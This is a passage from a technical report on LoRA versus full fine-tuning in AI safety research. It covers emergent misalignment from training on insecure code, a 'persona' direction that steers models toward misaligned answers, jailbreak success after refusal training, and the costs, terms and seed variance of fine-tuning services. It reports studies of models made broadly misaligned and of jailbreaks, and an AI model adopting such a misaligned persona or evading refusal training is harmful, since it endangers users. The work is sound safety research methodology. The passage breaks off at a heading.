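| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3% | 0.145 |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6% | 0.142 |

The researchers had predicted that rank 1 would give more misalignment at every learning rate. This failed at the lowest learning rate, where the rank-1 adapter learned nothing. As the loss falls, misalignment first rises and then mostly declines, so they attribute the pattern to rank and learning rate together. At rank 64, changing only the learning rate reduced misalignment from 5.1% to 0.6%.

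Full fine-tuning could have stayed near zero simply because of a badly chosen learning rate. To check this, they trained the instruct model with five different settings. The last column is calculated from their counts and covers only coherent answers in prose:

| Setting | Misaligned, of 800 | Answers in code | Final loss | Misaligned share of prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶, one pass | 6 | 596 | 0.159 | 3.1% |
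| 10⁻⁵, one pass | 7 | 360 | 0.178 | 1.6% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵, one pass (main) | 1 | 702 | 0.202 | 1.1% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵, three passes | 0 | 689 | 0.088 | 0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵, one pass | 0 | 776 | 0.277 | 0% |

No full fine-tuning setting produced more than 7 misaligned answers out of 800, compared with 38 for the main LoRA run with the same seed. But the loss after one pass was lowest at the lowest learning rate, which suggests that the rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ used in the main full fine-tuning run was too high. The main comparison with LoRA therefore used a full fine-tuning run that was probably not well tuned.

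The two methods also used different training programs and chips. LoRA ran in a program that Drake and Eberstadt wrote, while full fine-tuning used Hugging Face's standard trainer, which limits the size of each gradient. To remove these differences, they ran LoRA through the full fine-tuning script on an H100. LoRA still gave 3.5% on the instruct model, both at its usual learning rate and at the rate used for full fine-tuning. This control used only one seed, but its result is close enough to the pooled 3.41% to make the trainer and hardware unlikely explanations.

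In the shared script, LoRA ended at a loss of 0.16 to 0.17, below the 0.20 of the main full fine-tuning run, so a better fit to the data does not explain why full fine-tuning produced less misalignment. The fairest comparison uses the full fine-tuning run with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, whose loss of 0.159 matches LoRA's. That run gave 6 misaligned answers out of 800, and LoRA gave 28. This is direct evidence that models with the same loss can generalize differently, although it comes from one run per method.

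Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether full fine-tuning produces little misalignment because it changes the weights too much. They penalized the distance between the new weights and the original ones. A stronger penalty stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, and misalignment never rose above 1.1%. A smaller update alone therefore does not produce emergent misalignment.

### Answers written as code

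The fully fine-tuned models often answered everyday questions with code. In the main run, 702 of 800 answers were code. The misalignment score counts only prose, so a model that answers mostly in code has far fewer chances to give an answer that counts as misaligned.

The paper's appendix has enough data to count only the answers in coherent prose for the first three seeds. Of these, full fine-tuning gave 12 misaligned answers out of about 357 (3.4%), and LoRA gave 123 out of about 1,815 (6.8%). Counting only these answers shrinks the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning from tenfold to twofold.

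This count may overstate how much misalignment full fine-tuning on insecure code causes. Models fine-tuned on secure code gave 8 misaligned answers out of 2,400 under the same method, close to the 12 from insecure code, so the insecure examples may not have caused most of those 12. The prose answers may also differ from those the model would have given had it not switched to code.

Drake and Eberstadt tested the problem in two other ways. On the Coder version of the model, prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%, and at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned. They also evaluated the main model after 11 training steps, when most answers were still prose, and found 6 misaligned answers out of 800, compared with 7 for the secure-code control. Both tests support a real difference between the methods, but neither establishes that it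 is as large as tenfold.

Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the prompt format before training. With Qwen's own chat format, LoRA still produced misalignment at a rate of 2.1%, compared with 0.1% for secure code. Drake and Eberstadt did not run the matching full fine-tuning experiment on the general model.

### One model family

All the evidence for a difference between the methods comes from Qwen2.5. A single run on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct also showed more misalignment under LoRA, with 16 misaligned answers out of 400, compared with 1 out of 160 under full fine-tuning. On Google's Gemma-2-27B, LoRA produced misaligned answers 1.7% of the time after training on insecure code and 0.5% after training on secure code, a difference too small to be useful for comparing the methods.

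Newer models may not show the effect. Domingues and colleagues used the same rank, α, scaling and learning rate to fine-tune eight more recent open-weight models on 13 datasets. After training on insecure code, the share of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions averaged 0.00. In wider tests, however, discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase. Repeating the LoRA comparison on these models would therefore require more than the original eight questions.

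In the same study, LoRA may have hidden misalignment in Qwen3.8-27B, which barely changed after training on any of the 13 datasets. Most of the model's layers mix information between tokens with a state-space mechanism instead of attention. The adapters did not cover that mechanism, and they reached attention in only 16 of 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues suggest this may explain the null result. Without a full fine-tuning run, it is unclear whether the model resists emergent misalignment or the adapters missed the relevant weights.

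### The persona explanation

Drake and Eberstadt attribute their results to a pattern that exists in the model before fine-tuning. At each layer, the model represents a token as a vector of 5,120 numbers. They averaged these vectors separately for misaligned and aligned answers, and took the difference as a "persona" direction. Earlier studies had found similar directions in other models.

The direction can cause misaligned answers. Adding it to the activations of a model that shared only pretraining with the model it came from raised the rate of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same size. Removing the matching direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut that model's rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

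The explanation has four steps:

1. At the start of training, moving towards the persona lowers the loss on insecure code. The slope of the loss is −0.52 for insecure code, −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction.
2. A small adapter cannot easily build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it relies on the persona, which also affects unrelated answers.
3. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to build a narrow mechanism. After training, moving along the persona direction hardly changes the loss, with a slope of −0.004.
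4. Bad medical advice is already close to general misalignment, so fitting it makes the model broadly misaligned under either method.

The account predicted that LoRA would also misalign the model on medical advice, and a later run gave the 25 to 28% reported above. It also fits the drop in LoRA's misalignment rate from 4.75% to zero when the training prompts presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, because that framing explains the code without a harmful persona.

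The measurements of how the model moved are weaker evidence. Drake and Eberstadt compared activations before and after training and calculated the cosine between the change and the persona direction. A cosine of 1 means movement straight towards it, and −1 means straight away from it. The result depended on the probe, the text that the model processed during the measurement:

| Instruct model, insecure code | Answers used to find the direction | Independent answers |
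|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the independent answers, LoRA moved the instruct model slightly away from the persona, which contradicts the simple explanation. Only the ranking of the methods is the same on both probes. Full fine-tuning moved the model about as far from the persona after training on secure code as on insecure code, so that movement is weak evidence of how the harmful examples affected it.

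Another check failed outright. Drake and Eberstadt built a second persona direction from the original model's answers to prompts asking it to be evil or ethical, without any data on emergent misalignment. LoRA's weight changes had concentrated on the first direction at 3.7 times the chance level, and Drake and Eberstadt expected them to concentrate on the second too. The concentration was at most 1.5 times chance, about the same as in their control models.

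Using the direction to steer the model towards the persona throughout full fine-tuning on insecure code did not increase misalignment, and 12 of 2,400 answers were misaligned both with and without steering. Steering the model away from the persona during training on bad medical advice increased misalignment from 19% to 28%, presumably because the optimizer compensated for the steering. Trying to prevent misalignment by suppressing the direction could therefore make it worse.

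The previous section's rule of thumb also suggests that the adapter had enough capacity to store the data. By that rule, 6.1 million tokens need at most about 3 million adapter parameters, and even a rank-1 adapter for this model has 8.4 million. At rank 32, the adapter reached a lower loss than the main full fine-tuning run. If low rank causes the misalignment, it more likely does so by changing which solution the optimizer reaches first. The results do not separate this effect from that of differences in learning rate.

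### What LoRA preserves in refusal training

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. It tested three models of 7B to 14B parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Both methods made the models about equally safe, but full fine-tuning lowered their scores in mathematics, science and programming, while LoRA kept those scores close to the original ones. A rank of 1 was enough for LoRA to achieve this. A study of how much safety training reduces a model's abilities would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which method it used.

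The paper explains this with a simplified linear model. Suppose the new task needs an update of rank r₀, the adapter has a larger rank r, and the old ability is spread over d dimensions. The error that LoRA adds on the old task is then at most about

C × (r − r₀) / d

where C is the error of a model that has lost the old ability completely. Refusal seems to need few dimensions and reasoning many, so the added error is small. Full fine-tuning reaches an error of at least C in the same model. As the theory predicts for a simpler ability, LoRA lost its advantage on a 1.5B model that followed instructions but did not reason.

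The paper used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which confounds the comparison. If full fine-tuning works best at about a tenth of LoRA's rate, the shared rate may have caused some of the damage to reasoning. The paper does not report a run with separately tuned rates.

The damage also varies greatly between models. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* reports these results for supervised refusal training on the same jailbreak examples as its DPO runs:

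| Model and method | Successful jailbreaks, WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |

LoRA stopped nearly all jailbreaks on Llama with little loss of ability, but on Qwen many more jailbreaks succeeded with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Adding general-purpose examples to the full fine-tuning data raised Llama's MMLU score to 63.4%, but 15.3% of jailbreak attempts succeeded. Training data can therefore matter as much as the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

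### When tuning closed the gap in safety classification

Some differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning disappear once both methods have suitable settings. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and the other a decoder, which predicts text from left to right as chatbots do. With learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 points of balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

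They then searched six learning rates for each method on the encoder. At the selected rates, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1% over 15 seeds each. The 90% interval for the difference lay within the 2-point margin they had set before the first runs, so they could call the methods equivalent. The best rate for both methods was a quarter of the original, but LoRA had lost much more accuracy than full fine-tuning at the original rate.

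On the decoder, a change in the training examples closed the gap without new learning rates. Each example originally ended with a one-word verdict, and the new version added a sentence explaining it:

| Decoder training target | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Verdict and reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |

The reason comes after the verdict, so it cannot influence the answer at test time and must have helped by changing what the model learned. Alderete and colleagues replaced the reasons with one fixed sentence of similar length, and LoRA scored only 78.2%, which shows that extra length alone does not help. Part of the benefit depends on what the reason says about the prompt, since reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label kept about 60% of the gain. Halving the learning rate of the verdict-only LoRA model also raised its score by 1.7 points, so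 some of the apparent benefit of reasons may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

Accuracy on familiar prompts did not reliably predict behaviour on new ones. The two decoders trained with reasons were almost equally accurate on the original test, but the LoRA decoder wrongly flagged 29% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, and the fully fine-tuned decoder flagged 34%. These rates varied by 13 to 18 percentage points between seeds, so the difference may be due to chance, but the results are also too variable to show that the two methods generalize equally well.

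### Different weights at the same accuracy

LoRA and full fine-tuning can leave different traces in the weights even when their task scores match. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weight matrices before and after training by singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads one input direction v and writes one output direction u, and σ sets its strength. The researchers used the term "intruder dimensions" for strong directions in the trained matrix that had low cosine similarity to every direction in the original. LoRA models had many of them among their ten strongest directions, at ranks up to at least 256 on LLaMA2-7B. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none. A LoRA model of rank 2,048 had none, which suggests that low rank contributes to them.

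These directions affected behaviour outside the training task. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, reached about the same accuracy on six text-classification tasks with both methods, but usually lost less of its original language ability with LoRA. With other choices of α and learning rate, it lost more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, at nearly the same task accuracy. Reducing the strength of the intruder dimensions restored much of the lost ability and hardly changed the task score. Shuttleworth and colleagues thus traced a difference in generalization to specific parts of the weights, but they did not test whether intruder dimensions contribute to emergent misalignment.

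Changing other training settings does not always change how a model generalizes at a given loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested several learning schedules on one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong run that was better aligned on unrelated questions at a similar or lower training loss. In Qwen2.5-32B, by contrast, switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning changed the misalignment rate even at the same loss.

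## Training through a paid service: Tinker

LoRA also lets researchers train a model without renting a GPU. Because the original weights stay frozen, a company can keep one copy of a model in memory while many customers train their own adapters on it. Thinking Machines sells this service as Tinker, which launched in October 2025. Anyone has been able to sign up since December 2025, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*. The customer writes the training loop in Python, and Tinker runs the computation on its servers and charges by the token.

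Every Tinker run trains a LoRA adapter, with a default rank of 32 (Thinking Machines, *LoRA Primer*). A study that compares LoRA with full fine-tuning therefore has to do the full fine-tuning elsewhere.

### The training loop

Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, by an AI safety group that had early access, describes the main calls:

- forward_backward takes a batch of token sequences and a loss. The server runs both passes and adds the resulting gradients to those it already holds for the adapter.
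- optim_step uses the accumulated gradients to update the adapter.
- sample generates text from the model with its current adapter.

A supervised run alternates forward_backward and optim_step. The customer gives each token a weight, usually 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response. A reinforcement learning run first calls sample to generate rollouts. The customer's own program then grades the rollouts, computes the advantages and passes them to forward_backward. Because grading happens on the customer's side, the reward can come from any program or model.

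Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* lists built-in versions of PPO and GSPO, among others. They have no penalty for drifting from the reference model, so a customer who wants one has to subtract it from the reward.

### Two experiments on Qwen3-8B

In mid-November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed Qwen3-8B at $0.44 per million tokens trained, $0.60 per million generated and $0.195 per million prompt tokens. Cached prompt tokens cost $0.039 per million. The training and generation prices had not changed since July.

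Supervised training on 50 million tokens costs:

50 × $0.44 = $22

For reinforcement learning, take 300 steps with 64 problems per step, 16 rollouts per problem and 4,000 tokens per rollout:

300 × 64 × 16 × 4,000 = 1.23 billion tokens

Generating the rollouts costs $737 and training on them costs $541, or $1,278 in total. Prompts of 500 tokens would add between $75 and $98, mostly because forward_backward has to process them too. A drift penalty also requires the original model's probabilities for every rollout. Those would add about $240 at the prompt price, or $541 if the customer gets them through the training client, which charges the training price even for a forward pass alone.

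*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists the rates before 17 July as $0.40 for both training and generation. The July increase therefore raised the cost of the supervised run by 10% and that of the reinforcement learning run by 30%.

### When renting is cheaper

Renting is cheaper than Tinker if the share of rental hours spent on useful work is above

rental cost per million tokens at full use / Tinker's price per million tokens

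An H100 running at 40% of peak speed with recomputation can train an 8B model with LoRA on about 30 million tokens per hour. At $3 per hour, that is $0.10 per million tokens, compared with $0.44 on Tinker, so renting is cheaper if the GPU spends more than 23% of the rented time training. At Nebius's rate of $4.50 per hour, the threshold is 34%. The supervised run costs $22 on Tinker, which would pay for 7.3 hours on an H100 at $3 per hour. Training takes 1.7 hours, so renting is cheaper if downloading, debugging and everything else take less than 5.7 hours.

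Huynh, writing for a company that rents out GPUs, puts the threshold at 40 to 50%. But the article's own figures, 14 million tokens per hour on an A100 that costs $1.30 an hour, give a threshold of 21% at the current price.

The cost of renting GPUs for the reinforcement learning run depends on how fast they generate text. Suppose each H100 works on 100 rollouts at once, with an average of 2,000 tokens each in the KV cache. Every pass reads about 46 GB of weights and cache, which limits each GPU to 7,300 tokens per second. Generation would then take 47 H100-hours, or 94 at half that speed, and training would take another 41. The total of 88 to 135 hours costs $264 to $405, so renting is cheaper than Tinker if the GPUs are busy for more than 21 to 32% of the time they are rented. A group with working code can easily exceed that, but one still debugging its set-up may not.

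For larger models, whether Tinker is cheaper than renting GPUs depends on the type of model. The table compares the price of supervised training on 10 million tokens with Tinker to the price of renting the smallest practical LoRA set-up for four hours. It also gives the price of the reinforcement learning example on Tinker.

| Model | 10M tokens on Tinker | H100s for LoRA | Four hours' rent | RL example on Tinker |
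|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $4 | 1 | $12 | $1,278 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, dense | $41 | 1 | $12 | $11,900 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $7 | 4 | $48 | $1,900 |
| Inkling | $56 | 32 | $384 | $12,600 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $48 | 32 | $384 | $12,700 |

Tinker prices MoE models by their active parameters, so customers don't pay for the memory that holds the rest. A small experiment on a trillion-parameter model therefore costs about an eighth as much as renting a cluster for an afternoon. The dense 27B model fits on one H100, and renting that GPU is cheaper than using Tinker if it is busy more than about 8% of the time. Tinker's prices don't always rise with model size. Training Qwen3.5-4B costs $0.737 per million tokens, which is more than training Qwen3-8B.

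Tinker charges more per token for training with longer contexts. Training Kimi K2.6 costs $15.40 per million tokens with a 128,000-token context, compared with $4.84 with a 32,000-token context. Qwen3-8B is available only with the 32,000-token limit, which is slightly too short for the longest reasoning traces.

Per-token pricing suits software agents because the customer doesn't pay for the model while tools run. But agents reread their context at every turn. An agent that takes 25 turns with an average context of 15,000 tokens reads 375,000 prompt tokens. On Qwen3-8B, those tokens cost 1.5 cents if all of them are cached and 7.3 cents if none are, while generating 10,000 tokens costs only 0.6 cents.

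### Other services

| Service | Training offered | Billing |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker | supervised, preference and reinforcement learning; LoRA only | per token |
| Together AI | supervised and DPO | per token, with a minimum per job |
| Fireworks AI, serverless | much the same as Tinker; LoRA only | per token |
| Fireworks AI, dedicated | LoRA or full fine-tuning | from $8 per GPU-hour |
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning on the closed model o4-mini | $100 per hour of training |

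Together AI is cheaper than Tinker for many ordinary supervised runs. It charges $0.34 per million tokens for Qwen3.5-9B, while Tinker charges $1.463. Together AI's price for DPO is $0.84 per million tokens. However, it has a minimum charge per job, from $4 for small models to $60 for Kimi K2.6, so short runs can cost more than on Tinker. Ten small-model runs of a million tokens each would cost $40 on Together AI, compared with $4.40 on Tinker with Qwen3-8B. Together AI also lists slightly higher prices for a smaller group of models, such as $0.38 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. These prices are probably for full fine-tuning. If so, a full fine-tuning control run on 50 million tokens would cost $19.

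Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, is the closest alternative to Tinker for reinforcement learning. For Qwen3.8-27B, it charges the same as Tinker for training and generation, but $1.86 per million prompt tokens compared with Tinker's price of about $0.70. It also has a guide for moving code from Tinker, so a group could switch without starting again. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* describes its dedicated service, which customers can use only after a consultation. The dedicated service costs $8 per H100-hour, nearly three times the working price, but Fireworks AI manages the cluster and uses route replay to keep MoE models stable.

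OpenAI's service gives the researcher much less control than Tinker, because the researcher supplies prompts and graders and OpenAI runs its own algorithm. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour, plus the tokens of any OpenAI model used as a grader. The hourly charge covers generation, grading, weight updates and validation, so a slow grader raises the bill, whereas on Tinker it would only delay the run. OpenAI doesn't charge for queueing or for training lost through its own errors.

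Closed services can still be useful for safety research. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o using OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service, although they couldn't examine the model's weights or activations.

### Custom losses and activations

A customer can also write a new loss for Tinker. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how this works without running the customer's code on the server:

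1. The server runs a forward pass and returns the log-probability ℓᵢ of each target token.
2. The customer's computer calculates the loss L and its derivative cᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ for every token.
3. The server runs forward and backward passes on a new loss, Σ cᵢℓᵢ, with each cᵢ held constant.

By the chain rule, the new loss has the same gradient as L. The method takes 1.5 times the computation and up to three times as long. It probably doubles the token bill, because Tinker charges the training price for the extra forward pass too. DPO can use this method, since its loss combines two responses. On Qwen3-8B, DPO would cost about $0.88 per million tokens plus the cost of the reference probabilities, close to Together AI's price for models of similar size.

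The loss function receives only log-probabilities, which rules out some safety experiments. A researcher can penalize a model for what it writes, but can't add a penalty on activations or on the distance between the new and old weights. Drake and Eberstadt could not have used their distance penalty or their activation steering on Tinker. Redwood Research expects research on model internals to need more access than Tinker gives.

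A researcher can read activations after training by downloading the adapter and running the model elsewhere. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes exporting it as an adapter or merging it into a complete model. Exports from several steps would show how the activations changed during training. Running Qwen3-8B takes one H100. Running Kimi K2.6 in 16 bits takes four nodes at $96 an hour, so studying that model's internals requires a cluster that the researcher didn't need when training through Tinker.

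Checkpoints can also store the optimizer's running averages, so a researcher can train one model to step 100 and continue from there under several conditions. Any differences in the results then can't be due to differences in early training. Other Tinker users can load a published checkpoint, but only the exported version is useful outside the service.

Customers may not be able to download checkpoints of the newest models at first. When Thinking Machines Lab introduced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026, customers could fine-tune it but couldn't download their checkpoints until the company released the weights, which it planned to do the following week.

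### Retired models

Thinking Machines retired 19 models from Tinker on 12 June 2026, including every Llama model, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The retired models include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, the two that the company had used for the reinforcement learning experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*. Customers can no longer repeat even the LoRA runs from those experiments on Tinker.

Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* recommends a replacement for each model, but the replacement can be very different. The replacement for the Llama-3.1-8B base model is Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which a different company trained on different data. The replacement for Qwen3-32B is Qwen3.6-27B, which Thinking Machines then scheduled for retirement on 23 October, only four months later. The company advises customers not to depend on any one model. This advice is reasonable for a commercial product, but a replication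 has to use the same model as the original study.

Since most of these models have open weights, another group can still repeat the experiment on rented GPUs, but it would have to rewrite the training loop and match details that papers often leave out. For example, Thinking Machines sums the loss over all the tokens in a response, while some other software averages it. Summing gives long responses more influence than averaging within each response. This difference alone could change how strongly a model learns a harmful behaviour that appears mainly in long responses. A paper based on Tinker should therefore come with the exported adapter, the data and the complete loss settings.

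### Content rules and privacy

Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) prohibits uses that promote violence or harm, and anything else the company considers harmful or objectionable. It also bans sending malicious code through the service, and it has no exemption for research. Training a model on bad medical advice or insecure code could break these rules, depending on how the company interprets them.

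Thinking Machines has more specific rules for its own Inkling models. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids removing a model's safeguards to produce prohibited content. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that, in its own safety tests, the company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models. Outside researchers who want to run such a test should get written permission first, which the policy allows for.

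Thinking Machines can suspend an account immediately if it finds a violation, and the customer could then lose their results. Customers whose accounts close for other reasons normally have 30 days to download their work, but the terms don't promise this to customers who broke the rules. Exporting checkpoints during the project protects against this loss.

The privacy terms are better for researchers. Thinking Machines promises not to train on customers' data or share it with others for that purpose. It may still monitor prompts, datasets and outputs, and its staff may read them. A group with confidential data, such as unpublished jailbreaks for a commercial model, may prefer to use its own GPUs.

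### Credits for safety research

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* promised grants for safety work without giving an amount. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* then offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per grant. Suggested topics include emergent misalignment, reward hacking, safeguards that survive further training, and whether small runs can predict the results of large ones. At the November prices, $50,000 would pay to run the reinforcement learning example 39 times on Qwen3-8B, but only four times on Qwen3.8-27B.

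Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) require researchers to get the company's written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or mentions it. This would probably cover most papers produced with the grant's credits, including any that reported a safety problem in Inkling. Published work must also carry an open licence.

The terms also give Thinking Machines permanent permission to use the resulting papers and datasets, including to train its own models. A dataset made to test for deception could end up in a future model's training data, which would make the test less reliable for that model. A researcher could avoid this by asking for different terms in a separate agreement, which the programme allows, or by paying for the part of the project that creates the test.

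Credits expire after 12 months and cannot cover university overheads. Government employees cannot apply unless they work for an accredited academic institution, which excludes the staff of most government AI safety institutes.

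## Seeds, controls and sweeps: counting the runs in one study

Whether a group rents GPUs or pays by the token, the price of one run is only a small part of the price of a published result. Drake and Eberstadt's study of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B is a good example, because its appendix lists nearly every run. The central comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning took:

2 starting models × 2 datasets (insecure and secure code) × 2 methods × 5 seeds = 40 runs

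The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In LoRA, it sets the starting values of matrix A and the order of the training examples. Full fine-tuning adds no new matrices, so the seed mainly sets the order of the examples.

The other experiments needed at least 93 more runs:

| Purpose | Extra runs |
|---|---|
| LoRA at other ranks, learning rates and model sizes | 18 |
| Full fine-tuning with other settings | 8 |
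| LoRA in the full fine-tuning script | 8 |
| Chat format, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma | 8 |
| Medical, financial and sports advice | 12 |
| Penalty on distance from the original weights | 3 |
| Preventing misalignment during LoRA training | 10 |
| Steering during full fine-tuning, at 7B and 32B | 26 |

Drake and Eberstadt don't report GPU-hours, so the next table assumes that, for a 32B model, each full fine-tuning run uses eight H100s for one hour and each LoRA run uses one H100 for two hours. These times include loading and saving the model.

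| Runs | Number | GPU-hours each | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 27B and 32B | 58 | 2 | $348 |
| Full fine-tuning, 32B | 57 | 8 | $1,368 |
| LoRA, 7B and 14B | 8 | 1 | $24 |
| Full fine-tuning, 7B | 10 | 2 | $60 |
| Total | 133 | | $1,800 |

The central 40 runs account for $600 of this. These figures cover only runs that worked.

### What one seed could have shown

The table below gives the percentage of misaligned answers in each of the 40 runs.

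| Method, starting model, training code | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, instruct, insecure | 4.75 | 5.12 | 5.50 | 2.88 | 0.12 |
| LoRA, instruct, secure | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| LoRA, base, insecure | 4.00 | 1.75 | 3.12 | 1.62 | 0.88 |
| LoRA, base, secure | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Full, instruct, insecure | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
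| Full, instruct, secure | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Full, base, insecure | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Full, base, secure | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

LoRA fine-tuning misaligned the instruct model in four of five runs. In the other run, which used seed 4, the model gave one misaligned answer in 800, the same as its control.

A group that ran only seed 2 would have found 44 misaligned answers under LoRA and none in the control, and might have called the effect reliable. If it had run only seed 4, it would have seen no difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning and might have concluded that the model resists emergent misalignment from insecure code. Running three seeds could also have missed the problem, because four of the ten ways to pick three of these five seeds leave out seed 4. Even all five runs give only a rough estimate of how often LoRA fails to produce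 the effect, since one failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

Training with seed 4 moved the model's activations 6.6 units towards the persona direction, compared with 2.0 for the secure-code control, but barely changed its answers. Drake and Eberstadt report that they left this seed out of the experiment that transplanted the direction into another model, because it produced only one misaligned answer, too few to calculate a direction from. The 2.8% misalignment in that experiment therefore applies only to directions from LoRA runs that produced enough misaligned answers to calculate one.

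### Why more answers cannot replace more seeds

These percentages contain two kinds of noise. The first comes from sampling: a model picks its tokens at random, so a second set of 800 answers would give a slightly different rate. For a true rate p and n independent answers, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 3.7% and n = 800, the standard error from sampling answers is 0.67 percentage points. Training adds a second source of variation, because another seed produces a different model with a different true rate. Sampling more answers from one model gives a more precise estimate of that model's rate, but no information about models trained with other seeds.

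With k seeds, the standard error of the average is s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the results between seeds. For LoRA on the instruct model:

- The five rates are 4.75, 5.12, 5.50, 2.88 and 0.12, with an average of 3.67%.
- Their standard deviation s is 2.23 points.
- The standard error is 2.23/√5 = 1.00 point.

With only five seeds, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from 0.9% to 6.4%. Treating all 4,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.30 points, less than a third of the correct figure.

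The standard deviation of 2.23 points includes some sampling noise. Removing it leaves √(2.23² − 0.67²) = 2.13 points, so even unlimited answers from the same five models would lower the standard error only to 0.95 points. Five more seeds would lower it to about 0.70. An H100 can generate 800 extra answers in a few minutes, but they would also all be answers to the same eight questions.

Seeds affect other safety measurements too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82 for the same 1B Llama model and training data, depending on the seed. Models with equal scores can still make different predictions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which two seeds both reach 60% accuracy but share only 20% of their predictions. A study of which jailbreaks succeed could therefore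 get different results from two models with the same overall score.

### How many seeds are enough

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to train a 35B mixture-of-experts model to reason in Greek. They compared several datasets and training recipes, then repeated one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This spread was larger than every effect they had measured from single runs, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

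They then calculated how many seeds per condition would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level:

k ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × s / Δ)²

With s = 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 seeds per condition, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes 40. But three runs give only a very rough estimate of s, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point difference could therefore take from 3 to about 400 seeds per condition.

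The first few extra seeds narrow the confidence interval most. A 95% interval extends 9.0 sample standard deviations either side of the mean with two seeds, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Intervals in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of reinforcement learning on simulated robots, followed the same pattern, shrinking by more than half between two and three seeds and by nearly half between three and five.

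Some outcomes need fewer seeds than others. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs, the model always reasoned in Greek, and the typical trace length stayed between 132 and 152 words. A pilot with a few seeds can show which outcomes are stable enough to measure with the number of seeds the study's budget allows.

### Seed variance in reinforcement learning

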